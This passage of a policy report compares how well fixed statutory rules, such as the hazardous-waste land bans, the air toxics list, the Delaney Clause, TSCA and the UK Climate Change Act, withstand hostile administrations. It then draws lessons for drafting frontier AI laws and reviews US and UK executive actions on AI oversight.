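The most important fallback concerned burying waste in the ground. Congress divided hazardous wastes into groups and set a date for each. Solvents and dioxins came first, 24 months after signing. Next came a group of wastes that California already restricted, under a ban that the U.S. Code still describes as "effective 32 months after November 8, 1984". The remaining wastes followed in three batches, the last at 66 months.

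By each date, the EPA had to either set a treatment standard, the level to which a company must reduce a waste's toxicity before burying it, or find that burying the waste untreated was safe. If the agency did neither, the ban took effect automatically. Congress made an exception for the first two of the three final batches. If the EPA missed those dates, a company could keep using a landfill that met the newest design standards, as long as it certified that it had no practical alternative. The exception ended at 66 months. The EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too little treatment capacity.

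Suppose a metal-plating firm buried a sludge that was in the last batch. Before 1984, the firm gained from every month that the EPA delayed. After 1984, it would have lost access to its landfill on May 8, 1990 if the EPA still had no standard, so it wanted the agency to finish one that it could meet. Industry would have asked for a rule even if the administrator disliked regulation. The fallbacks worked as threats because they were typically, as Porter described them, "more draconian" than the agency's usual requirements.

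The EPA met the deadlines for the land bans. It issued the solvent and dioxin rule one day before that ban would have started. On May 8, 1990, the last possible day, the agency announced that it had completed the restrictions, according to a press release collected in EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*. The same collection dates the standards for underground storage tanks to September 1988, 16 months after the 1984 law's deadline for the petroleum tank standards. Missing that deadline had no consequence for tanks already in the ground.

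Missed deadlines were normal at the time. In 1985, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the EPA had met only about 14 percent of its deadlines under environmental statutes. The EPA did much better on the land bans, probably because of the fallback. But it may have done so by moving staff from other work, in which case the fallback delayed some other rules.

Later governments kept the land bans, though Congress relaxed them in 1996 for some wastewater that water-pollution law already covered. Companies can no longer bury most untreated hazardous waste, so protection increased. Porter expected the new programme to cost $20 billion a year by the 1990s, compared with roughly $1 billion to $3 billion for the old one. The health benefit is much harder to estimate, because a leak from a landfill can take decades to reach a well.

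### A statutory list of toxic air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA decide which air pollutants were hazardous, then required it to set limits on them with an "ample margin of safety". Over the next twenty years, the agency listed eight pollutants and regulated seven of them. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* puts toxic emissions around 1990 at more than 2.7 billion pounds a year.

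Hostile leadership explains only part of this, because presidents of both parties were in office. The legal standard was also an obstacle. It required an ample margin of safety, but scientists could not identify a safe dose for many carcinogens, so the standard might have meant no emissions at all. Listing a chemical could have forced an industry to close, and officials could avoid that by not listing it.

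Congress responded in 1990 by naming 189 pollutants in the statute, so the EPA no longer had to prove that each one was dangerous. Congress also replaced the safety standard with a formula. For existing plants in a large industry, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. The EPA had to review its standards every eight years. Congress had set the list of pollutants and the method for calculating limits, but the EPA could update the limits as technology improved, without a new act.

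The EPA had ten years to cover every industry on its schedule. If a standard was more than 18 months late, state permit officials had to set limits plant by plant. The agency missed the final date, in November 2000, for dozens of industries. When the fallback came due in 2002, the EPA gave companies more time for the paperwork, and it finished most of the missing standards by early 2004. This fallback was weaker than the land ban because it depended on applications, permits and busy state officials. Companies also had little to lose from delay, since their plants could keep running.

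Even so, the EPA estimates that national emissions of air toxics fell by 74 percent between 1990 and 2017. Some of the decline came from cleaner vehicles and fuels, and the agency changed its estimation methods over the period, so how much the statute itself contributed is uncertain. But regulation expanded from seven pollutants to nearly all of the listed ones, which makes this the best evidence in the five cases that a fixed rule protected people when discretion had failed.

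The list has hardly changed. EPA's *Initial List of Hazardous Air Pollutants with Modifications* now has 188 entries. The agency removed a few over the years and added none until 2022, when it added the solvent 1-bromopropane.

The standards under the list have been easier to undo. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress repealed one air toxics rule in 2025, and the EPA repealed a Mercury and Air Toxics Standards rule in 2026. The Senate declined to take up a resolution against the EPA's repeal. President Trump also exempted many coal plants from stricter mercury limits for two years, under a clause of the 1990 amendments that allows exemptions where technology is unavailable and national security is at stake. Mercury is still on the statutory list, but the list alone does not limit how much a power plant can emit.

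### The Delaney Clause

Congress added the Delaney Clause to food law in 1958. It bars officials from approving any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists at the time could not say what a safe dose was, and the clause's supporters thought that officials of any party might give in to manufacturers and declare small doses safe.

The rule became stricter as chemical tests improved. In the 1950s, laboratories could often detect residues down to about one part per million. By the 1980s they could detect parts per billion, so the same wording applied to amounts a thousand times smaller. A computation threshold for AI usually becomes laxer over time instead.

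Congress was not willing to apply the clause in every case. In 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats. Consumers of diet drinks protested, and Congress suspended the ban the same year. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

Pesticides caused more lasting trouble. The EPA could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits when it regulated residues on raw food. But some residues become more concentrated during processing, and the law treated those as additives. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives the example of benomyl, a fungicide that concentrates in processed tomato products. The EPA could not consider benomyl's benefits when regulating those residues, however small the risk.

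The clause was too strict and too narrow. According to FoodReview, applying it strictly would have removed only about 55 percent of the estimated cancer risk from pesticide residues in food. The clause did not cover foods that have no processed form, which accounted for the other 45 percent. The National Academies estimated that a negligible-risk standard for all foods would have removed nearly all of the risk.

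In 1988, the EPA announced that it would allow pesticide residues in processed food if the cancer risk was negligible. A federal appeals court rejected this policy in 1992 because the statute contained no exception for small risks. According to the Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*, the EPA then agreed in a settlement to phase out some fungicides starting in 1996, and food processors asked Congress for help.

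A Republican Congress and a Democratic president replaced the clause for pesticides that year. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* describes the new standard as "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for residues in all foods, raw or processed, taking account of other exposures such as drinking water. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* (1998) lists growers, food processors, chemical suppliers and environmental groups among the act's supporters. The threatened phase-outs had given industry a reason to accept wider coverage and special protection for children, so the rigid rule led to a better agreement, though only after 38 years.

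Press reports at the time announced the end of the clause, but Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, pointed out that it appears in three statutes. It still covers colour additives, for example. In 1990 the FDA refused to allow one food dye, Red No. 3, in cosmetics because it causes cancer in male rats. Although the clause is an absolute ban, the agency took another 35 years to rely on it to withdraw approval of the dye in food, in January 2025, and did so after advocacy groups petitioned it.

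### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to restrict any chemical that posed an unreasonable risk. In this case, industry feared the regulator, and Congress responded with demanding requirements of proof rather than fixed rules. The EPA had to support a restriction with substantial evidence and choose the "least burdensome" one that would work. These requirements resemble the crippling provisions that Moe thought an agency's opponents would demand.

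The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most decisions about existing chemicals to the EPA, but Congress wrote a ban on making PCBs into the act itself. PCBs are a group of toxic oils that were used in electrical equipment, and production ended by 1979. The EPA used its discretionary power over existing chemicals only a handful of times. After a decade of work, it issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the rule in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome restrictions would be inadequate. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical for about 25 years.

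American consumption of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 1,000 tonnes a year by the mid-2010s. Lawsuits were a major reason. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces the modern era of asbestos litigation to a 1973 decision by the same Fifth Circuit. Liability thus achieved much of the reduction that the regulator could not, but only after companies had exposed large numbers of workers to asbestos.

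In 2016, Congress reformed the act with support from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering costs, and set deadlines for evaluating and regulating chemicals. But it left the agency considerable discretion over how to evaluate risk, and each administration since then has used a different method.

Federal regulation of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, shifted as administrations changed. As the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* recounts, the first Trump administration restricted its use in consumer paint removers in 2019. The next year it found that 47 of 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk, assuming that workers wore protective equipment. The Biden administration discarded that finding and judged the chemical as a whole, without assuming that workers wore protective equipment. In 2024 it issued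 a rule that phased out all but 13 uses. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule and the finding behind it. By then, the second Trump administration had proposed a new method, which Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes as rejecting the whole-chemical approach and letting the agency leave some uses out.

Asbestos rules have fared better. In March 2024, the Biden administration banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. In June 2025, the Trump administration told a court that it would reconsider the rule, a process that would take about 30 months, according to Inside TSCA's *EPA Plan To Rewrite TSCA Rule On Asbestos Leaves Ban’s Status Unclear* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported that the EPA dropped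 the plan three weeks later.

On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had standing, because none had properly shown that the rule harmed it. The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that the judges also declined to consider what the methylene chloride ruling means for later cases.

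The rule also does not cover asbestos already in buildings. According to *Deadly Gap in Asbestos Rule* (2026), titanium dioxide plants must protect workers within 180 days and remove asbestos gaskets within five years, but other chemical plants may keep their asbestos gaskets until they wear out, with no protections for workers.

If the EPA misses one of the 2016 deadlines, no restriction takes effect automatically, and chemicals stay on sale while the agency works. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reported in 2026 that the EPA still had to issue final rules for three chemicals and propose rules for fourteen more. One of the three was 1-bromopropane, the solvent added to the air toxics list in 2022.

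### The UK Climate Change Act

Gordon Brown's Labour government passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, when it was well behind in the polls. The Conservatives supported the act, although a theory of insulation might suggest that Labour was binding them. Their leader, David Cameron, wanted to go further. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*, he campaigned for independent experts to set the targets, a task that ministers kept. Both parties seem to have worried more about the temptations any government would face, including their own, than about each other.

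The act originally required an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050. Theresa May's Conservative government raised this to net zero in 2019 with the support of all the major parties, according to the BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation*. Ministers must also set a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about 12 years in advance. The independent Climate Change Committee advises them, and Parliament must approve each budget. Ministers can choose how to meet the budgets, but they must publish plans, and campaigners can go to court if the plans fall short. The High Court ruled against Conservative governments' plans in 2022 and 2024.

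The latest carbon budget was due by the end of June 2026. It limits emissions in 2038–2042 to 535 million tonnes, 87 percent below 1990 levels, and the Commons approved it by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that it came into force on June 26, four days early. No automatic fallback would have applied if the government had missed the deadline, so it met the deadline because it wanted to or because missing it would have been embarrassing. The Conservatives and Reform UK opposed the new limit, so the agreement between the parties had ended.

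Funding has been easier to change than targets. In October 2026, Andy Burnham's new Labour government kept the net zero target but cut £1 billion from its home insulation programme and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture projects. It did not need a vote on the target to do this. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) found signs of a further cut of up to £4.7 billion to the insulation programme, which would not need one either.

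Two opposition parties promise much larger changes. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) says a Conservative government would repeal the act and abolish the Climate Change Committee, while staying in the Paris Agreement. It complains that the act exposes ministers to constant lawsuits, which suggests the legal duties constrain them. Reform UK has also promised to scrap the net zero targets. The next general election is due by August 2029, and either party could repeal the act if it won a majority.

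British emissions are about half their 1990 level, a figure the Conservative document cites. Cheap gas, European rules and a tax on coal power caused part of the fall, and some of it happened before the act passed in 2008, so the act's contribution is uncertain. The act survived several Conservative governments, but those governments supported it, so its survival is weak evidence that a statute can restrain a hostile majority. Moe and Caldwell's prediction that insulation would fail under a parliamentary government has not yet been properly tested in this case.

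### What carries over to frontier AI

Legislators writing AI laws will face the same problem. If a hostile administration does nothing, the law determines who benefits. Under the land bans, inaction stopped companies from burying waste. Under the chemicals law, it leaves products on sale, and the deadline in the Gottheimer bill would work the same way. If inaction blocked release instead, developers would have a reason to lobby for prompt and competent reviews.

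Any fallback rule that applies when the agency misses a deadline would have to be one that developers could comply with. The land bans were credible partly because companies could treat most wastes before burying them. AI developers have no treatment that reliably makes a dangerous model safe. If a missed deadline stopped every new model, Congress might well suspend the ban, as it did for saccharin. A more durable fallback might require developers to pass a published set of outside tests, even if they were not very good, until the agency issued its own.

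The air toxics record shows the risk of naming dangers in a statute but leaving the limits to officials. A later administration could not delete the threats that the Gottheimer bill names, but it might set easy tests for them, just as the EPA can relax a mercury limit while mercury stays on the list. Absolute bans have the opposite weakness, because they can become too strict. If a law prohibited any model that gives measurable help to someone making a biological weapon, evaluators would probably detect slight help from ordinary models as their methods improved. The law would then start to ban those models too, repeating the problem with the Delaney Clause.

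The pace of technical change in AI is the main reason for caution about these comparisons. Mercury has not changed since 1990, so a list of pollutants could go decades with few revisions. Congress took 38 years to replace the Delaney Clause for pesticides and 40 to reform the chemicals law, far longer than a computation threshold stayed useful in the loss model. Even the air toxics formula, which adjusts to better technology, would be difficult to copy. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, it bases the standard on the five best performers. With only five to ten frontier developers, the top five would make up between half and all of the industry.

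Exposure is also much easier to measure in the older fields. Officials can sample air, test groundwater and count tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the public can see within a few years whether a weakened rule is increasing pollution. Severe AI accidents are too rare to track with annual figures, and a weakened safety test might look harmless until one happened. Most of the harm from chemicals and waste also builds up slowly, so a rule that arrives two years late still prevents much of it. But a model that helped someone start an epidemic could do its damage before the agency finished the rule.

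## What a successor can undo under the law

In the United States, a new president can cancel some policies alone in a day, while others last until both houses of Congress agree to change them. The table lists five kinds of reversal from easiest to hardest, and roughly how long each takes an administration that moves quickly.

| Act of reversal | Who has to agree | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking an executive order | The president | A day |
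| Withdrawing an agency's guidance | The head of the agency | Days or weeks |
| Disapproving a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act | A simple majority in each house, and the president | Weeks or months |
| Repealing an older rule by notice and comment | The agency, and often a court | One to three years |
| Amending a statute | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | Years, if it happens at all |

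### Orders, guidance and older rules

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with only a signature, as President Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. A conservative columnist raised the same problem with immigration policy in The Blaze's *11 years later, Trump’s immigration promises still aren’t law* (2026), complaining that Republicans had left most of their reforms in executive actions that a Democratic successor could largely erase on the first day.

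Guidance is an agency's published account of how it interprets a law or plans to use its powers. Agencies can issue it without notice and comment, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that they can change an interpretation the same way. They may still need good reasons for the change if people depend on the policy. In 2020, the Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a programme that gave protection from deportation to people brought to the country as children, because officials had not properly considered what those people would lose. The officials could try again with a better explanation.

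When an agency repeals a rule by notice and comment, courts check its reasons. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not explain​ed why it didn't simply require airbags. In 2009, the Court held that an agency need not prove a new policy better than the old one, but must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings or upsets plans people made in reliance on the old policy. An AI testing rule backed by detailed evidence about biological weapons would therefore be harder to repeal than one based on unsupported assertions.

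### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a recent rule much faster under a 1996 law, the Congressional Review Act. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), members have 60 legislative days after an agency submits a rule to introduce a resolution disapproving it. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days end, the next Congress gets a new 60 days. In the last change of administration, this let the new Congress introduce resolutions against rules that agencies had submitted since August 16, 2024.

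Congress used the procedure once in the act's first twenty years. According to Ballotpedia (2025), presidents had signed 42 disapprovals by December 2025, and Trump had signed 38 of them, including 22 that year.

A disapproval could leave an AI statute in force without the rule it depends on. Suppose Congress requires developers to test frontier models "as the Commerce Department's rules require", and the department issues its rule in October 2028. If one party wins the presidency and both houses that November, it can cancel the rule by simple majorities. Developers would still have a legal duty to test, but no tests would be specified. The department couldn't issue a rule that was "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorised it. This bar is not absolute, since agencies had reissued two disapproved rules by early 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's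 *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*. If the tests were in the statute, opponents would have to amend it to remove them.

Agencies can reduce the danger by finishing rules early. The Biden administration completed its most important environmental rules early enough in 2024 that Congress could not use the act against them. Congress disapproved only two of the more than 100 major rules that the administration issued in the exposed period without a court-approved deadline. Richard Revesz, who wrote about these figures for The Regulatory Review, ran the White House office that managed the timing, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Advocates who sued to speed up rules did worse, as five of the rules that Congress disapproved in 2025 had court-ordered deadlines in the exposed period.

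An agency's action is no longer safe from Congress once the 60 days have passed. If an agency never submitted a document because it did not consider it a rule, members of Congress can ask their auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whether the document was a rule. If the office finds that it was, the 60 days start then. Congress used this method in 2025 to cancel six federal land plans, one of them from 2022. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to notify Congress of guidance too, so that the review period starts and then ends. An agency that sets AI testing policy through guidance would be wise to follow this advice.

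Senator Cramer (2026), who defends the act, quotes its sponsors' argument that rules can be "surprisingly different from the expectations of Congress or the public". This is a complaint about bureaucratic drift, which a disapproval can correct. But when a new majority cancels a rule that the enacting Congress wanted, the act enables coalitional drift.

Courts have mostly stayed out of these disputes because the act bars judicial review. Most courts have read that bar as covering any claim under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is the Effect of Enacting a Congressional Review Act Resolution*. In 2025, Congress disapproved three permissions for California to set stricter vehicle standards, although its auditors and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that the permissions were not rules. *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* (Goldberg,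 2026) reported that a federal judge had ruled against the EPA's attempt to bring California's permissions under the act. The Senate still listed another disapproval of a California emissions decision for December 2, according to Newsroom America.

For now, divided government protects the Trump administration's own rules, because he can veto any disapproval that the new Democratic Congress passes.

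### Statutes and the money behind them

Congress now rarely changes statutes. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) counted 121 new laws between January 2025 and mid-October 2026. From the late 1980s to 2008, the average Congress had passed 440 by Election Day. Twenty-three of the 121 overturned Biden-era regulations, so the fast procedure accounted for nearly a fifth of everything Congress enacted. An AI statute passed in 2027 would probably keep its wording for years.

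Congress can cut the funding for a statute more easily than it can repeal the statute. Some budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, and in 2025 Congress used one to cancel $9 billion it had already approved for foreign aid and public broadcasting. A later majority could defund a model-testing office the same way, even without the 60 votes needed to repeal the duty to test.

Congress cannot make a law permanent. If an AI act said that only a two-thirds vote could repeal it, a later Congress could repeal that clause by an ordinary vote. Contracts are a partial exception. In 1989, Congress tightened the accounting rules for savings banks after regulators had promised some of them gentler treatment. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the new law stood but the government owed those banks damages. Contractual promises to companies can therefore make a reversal expensive, but a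 promise of lenient treatment does little for the public.

### Narrower readings of vague powers

Recent court decisions have made vague grants of power less reliable. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to stop the EPA from setting power-plant limits that assumed a shift away from coal. In February 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that an emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine, although some justices who agreed with the result did not.

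An administration that tried to license frontier models under an old law on trade or defence production would probably lose in court. The draft SAFE AI Act is less vulnerable to this challenge because it would expressly let the Commerce Secretary block a model. The doctrine mainly hurts officials who respond to a new danger with a power that Congress wrote for something else, yet the need to respond to new dangers is one of the main reasons for giving officials discretion.

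*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide what the statute means. For example, an act might cover models "trained with more than 10^26 operations" but leave unclear whether computation used to make synthetic training data counts. Under the old practice, one administration could have counted it and the next could have stopped. Now a court can settle the question for both. This makes it harder for a successor to change how a statute is interpreted, but also harder for an agency to update the interpretation. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts then mainly check that the agency stays within the limits of that power.

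The decision has also given successors a new argument for repeal. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to identify rules that conflicted with *Loper Bright*, *West Virginia* and other decisions, and to repeal them without notice and comment where they could. If courts let agencies skip that process, a rule based on a generous reading of a statute will be much less secure than its place in the table suggests.

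### Commissions the president can control

Until 2026, Congress could also protect a policy by giving it to a commission whose members the president could not freely dismiss. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members served seven-year terms. The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired the two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

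On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from being fired without cause. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them on the government's behalf, and that the president must be free to fire officials who exercise that power. The same principle would almost certainly apply to a commission that licensed AI models or fined developers.

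The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of agencies are now "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court set the Federal Reserve apart because of its history. On the same day, it left Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while she challenges her dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed* (Bomboy, 2026) described that decision as narrow. The justices did not decide whether members of specialist courts or lower-ranking officers can keep their protections. They also noted that some bodies only investigate and inform. Members of a board that published reports on AI accidents but could not issue orders might therefore still be protected from dismissal.

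In earlier cases of this kind, the Court struck out the protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute standing. The agency then keeps its powers, but the president can dismiss the people who exercise them. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, warned that Congress would struggle to take those powers back. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto a bill that removes it. He urged the Court to limit open-ended delegations more strictly. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court had upheld a broad delegation only a year earlier. But if his view gains support, a phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" is an obvious target for a legal challenge.

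Gorsuch also pointed to a 2026 rule that makes tens of thousands more civil servants easier to dismiss. The rule weakens Moe's idea of protecting a programme by staffing it with professionals.

The FTC's history suggests that independence already offered only modest protection. Trump named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair resigned within weeks, as is customary. Trump could have had a Republican majority without firing anyone, as soon as the Senate confirmed a replacement. Firing the Democratic commissioners removed a minority who might have objected in public or regained control later.

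Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a supermajority rule could force a president's appointees to win over a member from the other party. But a president can now dismiss that member and leave the seat empty. Either requirement could then stop the commission from acting, which would suit a president who wanted no regulation.

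Detailed statutes have therefore gained value relative to independent agencies. In the illustrative loss model, if independence had halved the chance of a hostile regulator, losing it would double how long a fixed rule outperforms discretion. Most of the studies of agency independence cover a period when Congress could give agencies stronger protection than it can now.

### A statute that nobody enforces

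A president can decline to enforce even a detailed statute. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law named the app and set the deadline and the penalties. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times while his administration negotiated a sale.

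Courts rarely intervene when an agency chooses not to enforce a law. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should normally not review such a decision, because the agency must decide how to use its staff and money. It left open the possibility of review if a policy was so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties. In 2023, the Court ruled that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants. The *Slaughter* majority cited that case when it described the power to sue as a core executive power.

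Missed deadlines are easier to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the plaintiff must identify a specific step that the law requires. A court could order the Commerce Department to issue a testing rule that the law required within 180 days, but it could not enforce a general duty to keep the public safe from AI. The court also cannot write the rule itself, so a hostile agency can issue it late and require only easy tests.

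Courts have even less power to keep an agency funded and staffed. The law generally requires presidents to spend the money that Congress appropriates, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid while a case continued, reasoning that private groups probably could not sue under the budget law. Two months earlier, it had let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 employees during another lawsuit. Courts also cannot make a president nominate anyone to an empty post. The National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases after Trump fired one.

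### Enforcement by somebody else

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Secretary can ask a court to halt a model, but a Secretary could make that power worthless by never using it. Legislators can reduce this danger by letting other people enforce the law too. State attorneys general are the most obvious candidates, since they do not answer to the president. Congress already lets them sue under the federal law on children's online privacy, and California's attorney general enforces SB 53. But they face elections too, have no right to see classified test results and may lack technical staff. Congress can also preempt the state laws they enforce.

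Private lawsuits are less suited to preventing catastrophes. In federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one, even if Congress has created a right to sue. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that about 6,300 of the people a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists could not claim damages because the agency had not sent their files to anyone. A citizen who feared an untested model probably could not sue until the model hurt someone. An employee fired for reporting a danger could sue much more easily, so a private right to sue is better suited to protecting whistleblowers than to enforcing testing requirements.

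Congress could instead pay private people to sue on the government's behalf, as it does for fraud against the government. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that this arrangement takes executive power from the president. The reasoning in *Slaughter* may support that view.

Duties that a statute places directly on companies are harder for an administration to suspend. A statute can require a developer to publish its safety framework by a set date without any rule or permit from an agency. The duty applies even if the president does nothing, and the next president can seek penalties for old violations. Federal law usually allows five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that broke the law in March 2027 could be sued until March 2032, more than three years into the next presidential term. In the TikTok case, the Justice Department sent technology companies letters assuring them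 that they had not broken the law, which suggests that a promise not to prosecute for now was not enough to reassure them. The threat of later penalties is weaker if companies expect the same party to stay in power, or if the current administration settles the cases for small penalties.

An automatic fallback, like the one for hazardous waste, takes effect when the agency misses a deadline, although someone still has to enforce it. If Congress cancelled the agency's testing rule under the Congressional Review Act, a properly drafted fallback would also take effect, and opponents would have to amend the statute to remove it.

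### Parliaments and the European Union

In Britain, an act of Parliament restrains ministers far more than it restrains the next majority. A 1988 act set out a scheme for compensating victims of crime, but ministers had still not brought it into force in 1994, when the Home Secretary introduced a cheaper scheme instead. The country's highest court ruled the next year that he could not bypass the act like this. The government then had Parliament pass a new act with the cheaper scheme.

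No British Parliament can bind the next. A 2011 act was meant to prevent prime ministers from calling early elections without the support of two-thirds of MPs. Boris Johnson's government failed to reach that number in 2019, so it passed a short act by simple majority and held the election anyway. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill for about a year, but it cannot block the bill if a Commons majority persists. Many acts also let ministers choose when they take effect. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, has never come into force. If an AI law were drafted that way, the next minister could decide whether it took effect.

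In the EU, a single national election changes much less, because it replaces only one of the 27 governments in the Council. An amendment to the AI Act needs a Commission proposal, Parliament's consent, and the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If the Commission opposes a change that the Council wants to make to its proposal, the governments have to be unanimous.

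These veto points slow change only when the institutions disagree. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they were in force eight months later. Enforcement is more concentrated than lawmaking, because the Commission alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The act mostly provides that the Commission "may" demand information or impose fines, which leaves little for a court to enforce if a future Commission does neither.

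## How AI oversight by executive decision fared when governments changed

In 2023, neither the United States nor Britain had a statute on frontier AI models, so presidents and ministers used powers they already held. A different party then took power in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. President Trump's administration later changed its own approach several times without an election.

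| Policy | What it asked of companies | Legal basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Report on very large training runs | Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Volunteer models for testing | The Commerce Department's general powers | Trump's officials kept it and renamed it twice |
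| UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Volunteer models for testing | Ministers' general powers | Labour kept it and renamed it after seven months |
| Trump's Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Nothing directly, since it was aimed at state laws | Agencies' existing powers | Agencies had not finished several of its tasks by May 2026 |
| Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Volunteer models for government review | The president's general authority | Officials finished the framework in August but kept it private |
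| White House accord (September 2026) | Promise controls and audits | None | The signers later accepted deadlines |

### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and the government's own use of AI among the long order's subjects. The binding part for frontier developers was a short set of reporting requirements. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Commerce Department could replace both numbers.

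The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry about its capacity to supply the country's defence. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished it when Biden left office, so the reporting duty still depended on his order. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told officials to look for actions taken under it that they should undo.

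The Defense Production Act itself did not change. A later president could use it to demand the same reports again, although courts now read old grants of power more narrowly.

Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Only the first complaint seems to apply to the requirement to report training runs. But Trump revoked the whole order at once, so nobody had to defend the parts worth keeping, as legislators might have done if they had been amending a statute.

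The government did not publish the reports, so it is hard to tell whether they made anyone safer. The duty also ended just as it was becoming relevant. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first known models above 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, the month after the revocation. Their developers may have had to report their plans while the duty was in force, but the government lost its right to receive later test results.

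### The institute that survived

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike NIST, the institute had no founding statute, although members of Congress have introduced bills to give it one. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart examined a new model from each company before release.

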